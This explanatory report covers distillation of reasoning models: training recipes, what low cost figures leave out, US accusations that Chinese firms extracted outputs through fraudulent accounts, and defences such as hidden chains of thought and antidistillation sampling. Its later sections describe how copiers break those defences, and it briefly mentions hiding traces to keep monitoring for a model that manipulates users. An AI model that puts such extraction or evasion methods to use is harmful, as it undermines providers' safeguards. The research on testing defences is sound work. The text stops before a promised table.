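# What cheap distillation of reasoning models means for the cost and spread of frontier AI capabilities

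## How reasoning is distilled, and what the low cost figures count

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or stronger. The technique is about a decade old, but it became a subject of public debate in early 2025, when several teams used it to make reasoning models for very little money. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long step-by-step working before it answers. In this working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, the model tries an approach, checks it, and often backs up to try another. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. By January 2025, a university group had a model that matched o1's preview version on some mathematics and coding tests, and the group put its computing bill at $450.

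If followers can copy the ability to reason at that price, the billions that leading developers spend may give them only a short lead, and policies that restrict access to computing power, such as export controls on chips, may constrain much less than governments hope. Whether followers can depends a good deal on which costs the low figures include.

### Training on a teacher's text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named distillation in 2015, trained the student model to match the teacher model's full set of probabilities, including the small ones on outputs the teacher did not choose. For a language model, this means minimising, at each step, the sum of −p(v) log q(v) over all tokens v, where p is the teacher's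 probability and q is the student's.

The cheap reasoning models of 2025 came from a cruder procedure. Their makers kept only the teacher's text and, at each step, minimised −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher had picked. This is supervised fine-tuning, the same further training that developers use to teach a model from human-written answers. It extracts less information from each token, but an outsider can do it. The 2015 method is impossible through an ordinary API, the paid interface through which customers send prompts to a model, because it returns text but not the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis from a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the newer use of the word "distillation" inaccurate for this reason, but that use has persisted.

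Distillation has four steps: choose the prompts, collect the teacher's traces, filter them, and fine-tune the student. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and sent each one to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, storing the trace and the answer. They dropped badly formatted items and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already solve. (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.) They then sampled 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters, on those examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

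Selecting the examples raised the student model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 questions. A model trained on the 1,000 selected examples scored 50.0%, against 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 picked at random. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, or one more correct answer than the selected set, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

Training on traces with correct answers seems to matter less than one would expect. Only 53.6% of the s1 examples were correct according to the grader Muennighoff and colleagues used. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Other teams routinely discarded wrong answers. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) later tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none improved the student significantly.

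### The results of early 2025

The $450 model was *Sky-T1*, from the NovaSky group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. The group used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the traces in a tidier format, and kept only those whose answers matched the known solution or passed the tests supplied with a coding problem. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used fewer problems in *LIMO*. They cut tens of millions of candidates down to 817, then read the solutions and picked those with clear structure and frequent self-checking. The solutions came from several sources, including human experts and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

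DeepSeek ran the largest of these experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model, describes fine-tuning six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems. Because DeepSeek owned the teacher, it could have trained the smaller models to match the teacher's full output probabilities. Epoch AI writes as though it did, but the paper describes plain fine-tuning on generated text.

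The table gives the main results as percentages. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions. The R1-Distill rows show the four student models from the Qwen family.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | Final training run | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (32B) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 152 chip-hours, about $450 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
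| s1 (32B) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | about 7 chip-hours | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO (32B) | R1, other models, human experts | 817 | – | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | R1 | 800,000 | – | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill 7B | R1 | 800,000 | – | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill 14B | R1 | 800,000 | – | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill 32B | R1 | 800,000 | – | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

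Small differences between teams' scores mean little. Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO all started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the teams measured its AIME score before distillation at 16.7, 26.7 and 16.5 respectively. The s1 figures also include the effect of software that adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop reasoning, which makes it continue. Without this, s1 scored 50.0 on AIME.

The larger patterns in the table are more reliable. Student size matters a lot. After training on the same 800,000 examples, the smallest student scored 28.9 on AIME and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6, compared with 79.8 for R1 itself. The number of examples also matters, despite what the papers' titles suggest. R1-Distill 32B, trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, scored 16 points higher on AIME, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match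 that. Gains were smaller on science questions than on mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.3 on GPQA Diamond, ahead of every student in the table, probably because that test depends more on knowledge, which a few thousand worked problems cannot supply.

Later recipes went back to large datasets. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build one, and ended with 1.2 million examples. They found that collecting up to 16 answers to the same question was a good way to get more data. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on the tests. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53.7 on GPQA Diamond, a reported gain of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's R1-Distill 7B. That gain may be overstated, because they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1. Their lead on AIME 2024, 69.0 against 51.3,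 depends less on whose measurement is used, since DeepSeek had reported 55.5.

### Four costs

At least four different bills lie behind a distilled reasoning model, and the famous figures mostly come from the smallest of them.

The final fine-tuning run is the cheapest. For s1 it took 16 chips × 26 minutes, or about 7 chip-hours. NovaSky paid roughly $3 per chip-hour (19 hours on 8 chips for $450), and at that rate the s1 run cost about $21. That figure covers only the last run and leaves out the trial runs a team needs to find its recipe. NovaSky first trained on mathematics alone, then added coding problems and saw its AIME score fall from 43.3 to 36.7, then rebuilt the mixture to recover the score. Its $450 covers only the last attempt. Hardly anyone publishes the computing used in earlier runs, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports it for Olmo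 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of all chip-hours, and more than 91% in every stage after the initial training. If NovaSky's work followed the same pattern, the whole project used about $5,000 of computing.

Collecting the traces comes next, and it can easily cost more than the training. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged a little over 5,000 tokens, or about 4 billion tokens in total. At an illustrative API price of $10 per million tokens, an outsider would pay $40,000 for them. The full cost would be higher, because DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only correct ones, and an outsider would pay for the rejected answers too. DeepSeek, running its own chips, put the computing cost of its fine-tuning data at $10,000. The 1,000 examples used for s1 were filtered from 59,000 traces. If all 59,000 also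 averaged 5,000 tokens, they would cost about $3,000 at the same price, some 140 times the cost of the training run. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than all the final training runs together.

The low cost figures also exclude the training of the student's base model, the model after its first, large training run. The academic teams paid nothing for theirs because Alibaba gives Qwen away, but training it still cost money. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, the same size as the student in s1, took about 1.05 million H100-hours of initial training, or some $3 million at $3 an hour. That is 150,000 times the H100-hours of the s1 run.

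The last cost is developing the teacher, and DeepSeek's two well-known figures each cover part of it. The company put the reasoning training of R1 at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour: $202,000 for a first model called R1-Zero, $10,000 for fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 proper. That training started from a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 put the training of V3 at about $5.6 million on the same assumption, excluding earlier research and experiments. The R1 figure likewise does not list the preliminary work on a smaller model that *DeepSeek-R1* mentions. Neither figure includes salaries or the purchase of a cluster. By DeepSeek's own accounting, R1 therefore cost about 20 times $294,000, and more if the experiments are included.

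### Why reinforcement learning still follows

Reasoning models can also be made without distillation, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at problems. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them by fixed rules for a correct final answer and the required layout, ignoring how the reasoning went. Each attempt's "advantage" was its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Over 10,400 steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9. Its reasoning traces grew longer and began to include self-correction, though it had no teacher's traces to imitate. The web text used to train the base model did contain answers from OpenAI's models, and their significance is disputed.

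One reason to distill is that a weak model learns little from reinforcement learning on hard questions. Under the formula, if all 16 attempts at a question fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. A weak model fails most hard questions this way. After imitating good traces, it sometimes succeeds, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. DeepSeek's own comparison fits this account. It trained a small model, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps and reached 47.0 on AIME. Plain fine-tuning on R1's traces had cost less and reached 72.6.

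Imitation also limits how good the student can get, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text and doesn't learn from its own mistakes. R1 improved further when reinforcement learning followed imitation. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand cleaned-up traces. The fine-tuned model scored 59.0 on AIME, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0.

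Published recipes have since settled on this order. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a reasoning model by supervised fine-tuning on traces, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, with gains at each stage. The last two stages are expensive. Morrison and colleagues count about 97,000 chip-hours for them at the 32-billion-parameter size, or about $290,000 at $3 an hour. That is close to DeepSeek's figure for R1, though the models differ greatly in size. Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy to the model writing out its practice attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects that developers with little computing power will still have to do this training themselves to get models that reason well across many kinds of task.

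### What the student already had

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples can do so much because the student met large amounts of reasoning in its initial training, and fine-tuning merely activates an ability already present. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states this more firmly, as something the s1 result reveals. The s1 result alone does not establish it, but a test by Ye and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned two Qwen models of the same size and architecture on the same 817 examples. The newer model, whose initial training had included much better mathematical and coding data, scored 57.1 on AIME, compared with 10.0 for the older one.

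The examples were identical, so the 47 points came from the base model. The experiment cannot separate general mathematical knowledge from exposure to worked solutions that resemble the traces, but the difference hardly matters for cost, since somebody had to pay for either one in the initial training. A small team with a capable base model can train it to reason for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and no later accounting has overturned that. But on AIME, every student in the table scored below its teacher, or in LIMO's case below the strongest of its several teachers. A developer building a frontier model has no stronger teacher to buy traces from, so it must pay in full for the base model and the reinforcement learning.

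## Claims that Chinese developers distilled American models, and the terms against it

Developers behind the frontier have stronger models to distill, if they can get access to them. Since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused six Chinese developers of training on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok without permission. The accusers tend to merge three claims that need different evidence: that a developer queried an American model on a large scale, that it trained its own models on the answers, and that this made those models much better. There is fairly strong public evidence for the first claim, patchy evidence for the second, and very little for the third.

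### DeepSeek and OpenAI in 2025

The first accusation came nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, told OpenAI. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of this but did not describe any. Nobody published the number of accounts involved, the volume of data taken or any of the prompts used.

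DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the DeepSeek-AI team wrote that they had trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They added that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They said they had not intentionally added OpenAI output in the final phase of that training.

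These denials do not cover all of R1's training data. The statement to the referees concerns reasoning examples, and the one in the supplement concerns the base model, but R1 also learned from non-reasoning examples that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. Outsiders cannot check either denial because DeepSeek has not published its training data. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, nevertheless told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe probably worked without OpenAI's examples. The replications are a good reason to doubt that DeepSeek needed those examples, but a weaker reason to doubt that it used them, since a developer that can manage without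 a rival's outputs may still save money by collecting some.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI was more specific in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026. The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models "for distillation in programmatic ways". If OpenAI is right about the code, there is little doubt that the querying was meant for distillation. But the memo concerned the training of R1's successor, so it does little to settle the argument about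 R1.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published the most detailed account from any provider, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic sent two senators a letter accusing Alibaba of a larger campaign, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic put the campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

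The table shows Anthropic's figures. In "agentic" tasks, a model works through many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic says it traced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
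| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing against its public product plans |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | – |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the February total, and DeepSeek, which gets most of the headlines, for less than 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces something like a reasoning trace. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of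 criteria, as a scoring program does in reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that the querying happened, but the totals are less certain than the developers' identities. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two. Some coordinated traffic could also come from a developer testing its own model against Claude, though that would not explain the prompts asking for imagined reasoning. Anthropic published a description of the evidence rather than the evidence itself, although it wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available". It shared the technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and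 the one prompt in its report is an approximation.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) describes the counts as providers' allegations that nobody has independently verified. Its publisher, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is an American policy group that wants stronger protection for the US lead.

In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, in a memo described in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He named no companies in the memo, Defense One (2026) noted. In July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3,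 released the week before.

The broadest accusation comes from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A, 8 September 2026). The agencies added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the "core" of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

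For each company, the agencies list the American models it queried and the skills it sought, but they don't provide the records behind the list. Some entries are hard to believe as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including every Claude and Gemini model on the list, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek issued later that year, but the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period had ended. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. The agencies may have good intelligence that they cannot release, but mistakes like these are a reason not to treat the advisory as conclusive.

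### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations each time. In April a Foreign Ministry spokesman called them groundless, as O'Brien reported. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply in July, after the claim about Kimi K3, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis, and argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be explained by copying.

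The ministry is right that Kratsios had published little evidence, but its argument from timing is weak. Fine-tuning is so quick that a developer with a base model ready could use a new teacher model almost immediately. If Anthropic's account is correct, the Chinese developer MiniMax began collecting outputs from a new model within a day of its release.

Chinese officials took a somewhat different line in private talks in Chengdu, also in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official quoted by Reuters in November, in a story AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). None of the six companies in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) had responded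 to requests for comment when the article appeared in September.

### From querying to training

OpenAI and Anthropic have direct evidence only that their models were queried, because they cannot see what happens to the answers. They infer training from the form of the prompts and the timing of releases. This inference is reasonable, since few people would pay for thousands of imagined reasoning traces for any other purpose, but it does not show which released model was trained on the outputs or what share of its training data came from them.

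Inspecting a finished model does little to show whether it was distilled from a rival's. A model that imitates ChatGPT's phrasing, or even calls itself ChatGPT, may have learned to do so from a rival's API or from web pages full of ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek has said that its base model was trained on many such pages.

The best public evidence of training on American models' outputs comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for its November story. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material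 in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents.

These papers show that the practice is real and that some researchers are open about it. But they cover modest projects and mostly small models, and they do not confirm that Kimi K3 was trained on the outputs of Fable, or R1 on those of GPT. Publishing the method is also rather different from using thousands of false accounts to conceal it, as a company might.

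The accusers go furthest beyond their evidence when they claim that the outputs made much difference. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' work. The scale shows that the companies found the outputs worth having, but not what their models would have been like without them. Billions of tokens could make a substantial fine-tuning set, but DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion, which it had to gather and process whether or not it used American models' outputs.

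An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kratsios had conceded in April, as quoted by Asia Times, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company. The September advisory does not settle the question, because it publishes no data to support its conclusion.

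These distinctions are quickly lost in political debate. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a "distillation attack" to create R1. He noted in support that DeepSeek's paper described using external data, but neither that nor anything else published by then established his claim.

### What the terms forbid, and whom they bind

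In February, Anthropic accused the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional access restrictions, which Fortune (2026) reported as an accusation of violating "corporate law". Distillation itself is not illegal (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne), so much of the legal case depends on those terms. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does not allow customers to train competing systems without its permission.

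Anthropic's terms bind only those who accept them, which includes anyone who opens an account, even under a false name. But a Chinese developer that buys access from a reseller may have no agreement with Anthropic, and although the reseller does, the developer can easily find another. Anthropic would have a stronger contract claim if it could show that the developer's own employees opened the accounts. Lying to get access might also support claims of fraud or computer misuse, which would not depend on who owns the outputs.

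Model outputs spread further once someone publishes them. Muennighoff and colleagues put their 1,000 Gemini traces online, where a developer can download and train on them without agreeing to Google's terms. The OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web data reached the company in much the same way.

Copyright would be more useful to the providers than their terms, because it binds people who never agreed to a contract, but it probably does not cover most model output. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025, and a reasoning trace that a machine wrote in reply to a short prompt has no obvious human author. Both companies' terms, at least as they stood in 2025, also gave the customer whatever rights the company had in the output. American officials appear to know that the law is uncertain, since in Chengdu they warned only that some of the conduct could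 amount to theft of intellectual property.

The terms would also be hard to enforce in court. No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce an American judgment, and a company with few assets in the United States has little to lose there. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, is more exposed. But a provider suing for damages would have to show that the defendant trained on its outputs and gained from them, the two points on which public evidence is weakest. The provider might also have to disclose how it detects distillation.

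No American provider appears to have sued any of the six companies. The accusers have turned to the government instead, although Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would partly close that gap. According to Just Security, the bill would give officials 180 days to identify the entities responsible, and the president could then freeze those entities' assets. The government would not have to prove a breach of contract in court, but it could act on evidence that is never made public.

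DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, and stated expressly that others may distil the model. An American company that distils R1 therefore has DeepSeek's permission. This weakens the Commerce Ministry's charge of a "double standard", which rests partly on the claim that American companies have distilled Chinese models. The same applies to Anysphere, the San Francisco company that, as O'Brien reported, built a recent version of its coding tool on an open model from Moonshot.

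### The providers' own training data

A more damaging charge of inconsistency concerns how the American companies got their own data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026) observes that the companies now complaining of theft are being sued by artists, authors and media organisations who say their work was illegally used for training. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on enormous quantities of other people's writing, mostly without asking, but object when others train on their models' output.

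Anthropic's February report accepts that distillation is a normal and legitimate method, and that developers routinely distil their own models. It condemns rivals for using false accounts and resellers to take capabilities from a service that was closed to them. SCSP makes the same distinction and says that it depends on authorisation. Taking capabilities in this way does differ from reading a public web page, but an author whose book was used for training without permission could say that authorisation was missing in that case too.

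A ruling that partly favored Anthropic could weaken the case against distillation. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on copyrighted books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If the same reasoning applied to distillation, Chinese developers would be free to learn from Claude's outputs but liable for the false accounts they used to get them. The providers' claim over access would then be much stronger than their claim over the capabilities they say they have lost.

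## Hiding the chain of thought as a guard against distillation

Providers have little legal protection against distillation, so they also try to make their models' outputs less useful to copiers. They mainly do this by withholding the reasoning trace and showing only the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. This hinders the cheapest copying, such as the fine-tuning run that produced s1 from Gemini's traces. It seems to be much less effective against a developer that can afford reinforcement learning, though the experiments supporting this are small.

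### What a trace adds to an answer

A student model learns token by token, so it has almost nothing to imitate if it sees only the answer to a mathematics problem, which may be a single number. A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens gives it 5,000 predictions to train on, which show how the teacher model split up the problem, which approaches it dropped and how it checked the result.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how much hiding a teacher model's worked solutions weakens a student model trained on its responses. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered 10,000 prompts, and Jiang fine-tuned the student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the responses. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after training on full worked solutions and 31.4% after training on final answers alone. Training on final answers alone did not lower its score on a coding test, probably because a program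 already contains the steps of its own solution.

The gap in mathematics is probably exaggerated. Deleting the working from a finished response should not change whether its answer is correct, but Jiang reports that the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The procedure may well have damaged many of the answers, in which case the student learned from faulty data. Jiang also removed all the working, whereas commercial providers hide the trace but still let the model explain its answer.

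### What the providers show

OpenAI hid the trace from the start. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, lists three factors in the decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model. It explains only the last at any length. A trace might reveal that a model is manipulating its user, but only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the trace to look acceptable. It also did not want to show users the unfiltered text. OpenAI conceded that hiding the trace "has disadvantages" and said it would teach the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, which helps people copying the model as well as users.

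Google at first showed Gemini's raw traces, but in 2025 it removed them from its API and then from AI Studio, its website for developers, as a Google employee explained in *Massive Regression*, a thread on the company's forum. Summaries replaced the traces. Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models, which return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers.

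All three companies now withhold the raw trace. Anthropic tells developers that the text they see is "never the raw chain of thought", and on many models it omits even the summary unless the customer asks for it. According to a reply on OpenAI's developer forum, customers must verify their organisation to receive reasoning summaries.

### Altering the text instead of hiding it

A provider that wants to keep showing traces could try to make them less useful for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known method, which changes how the teacher model samples each token.

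The provider cannot know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It works out which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase the proxy's errors on a chosen task, such as mathematics problems, and makes a second copy with that change. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, the provider compares the two copies. For each possible token v it computes

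Δ(v) = [log p_worse(v) − log p_proxy(v)] / ε,

where ε is the size of the change. If Δ(v) is high, the worsened copy finds v more likely than the original proxy does, so training on v should push a student in the same bad direction. The provider then picks a token with probability proportional to

exp(log p(v)/τ + λΔ(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's own probability, τ (the temperature) controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally. The provider has to run the proxy twice for every token, which makes each response more expensive.

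Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different model family. They could make distillation lower the student's score while the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly. Simply making the teacher's text more random did the same damage to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

A drop to 70% is still a large loss, because the unaltered teacher scored about 90% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Users would get roughly three times as many wrong answers. The text also becomes strange. In one example, a teacher running at about 71% accuracy is asked about a painter's sales. It starts its trace by repeating the word "fiber" over and over, then refuses to help with painting charges, and then solves the problem correctly.

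Later work has tried to reduce these drawbacks. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the reasoning fluent, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential passages so that a copier is less likely to notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished. On one general-knowledge test, the student's score fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. Paraphrasing, a gentler change, gave no protection in Jiang's test. The student scored 69.4% on MATH-500 after training on thoroughly paraphrased responses, slightly more than without the defence.

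### Tests against more determined copiers

Most of these results assume a passive copier, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) varied that assumption in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* They repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 GSM8K questions, at five strengths that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or higher. Against the passive copier, the highest of these strengths cut the student's accuracy by about 40%, leaving the student less accurate than before distillation.

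Deleting repetitive passages before training was alone enough to raise the student above its undistilled score at every strength. A copier who could also send twice as many queries as there were questions, and retry after wrong answers, recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three weakest strengths. Some APIs let the customer write the start of the model's response. With that feature and a larger query allowance, the copier recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at every strength.

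A provider could limit queries, but the defence makes this harder. It lowers the teacher's accuracy, so honest users also have to ask again, and a limit that allows for this leaves room for the copier too. When Libon and colleagues gave the copier only as many queries as an honest user would need, the student still recovered nearly all its accuracy at the higher strengths of the defence. Providers have more control over the interface, and Anthropic's recent models no longer let users write the opening of the response.

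Earlier tests measured the student straight after fine-tuning, but a serious developer would go on to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures students after both stages. It first retests antidistillation sampling on a student with 0.5 billion parameters, at a strength that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 30%. After fine-tuning, this student averaged 30.7% on three mathematics tests, compared with 38.0% for a student trained on unaltered traces. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 41.3%, compared with 40.6% for the other student.

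This result is weak evidence against the defence, because the same model averaged 40.3% after reinforcement learning with no distillation. The unaltered traces had brought almost no lasting benefit, so the defence had little to prevent. With a 3-billion-parameter student from Llama, Meta's open-weight family, distillation did help, and the defence worked. The student finished at 27.9% with unaltered traces, 24.3% with none and 22.3% with traces altered enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy by 10%. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered teacher was just a worse teacher. That would still protect the provider, though they doubt any provider would accept the 10% loss.

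Their results on summaries are stronger, and matter more because providers actually use summaries. They trained the Llama student on either the full traces of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher or text derived from summaries of those traces. After fine-tuning alone, the summary-based student averaged 14.9%, against 19.8% for the student trained on full traces. The table gives the percentage scores after reinforcement learning. Minerva and MATH-500 both use competition problems from the same collection.

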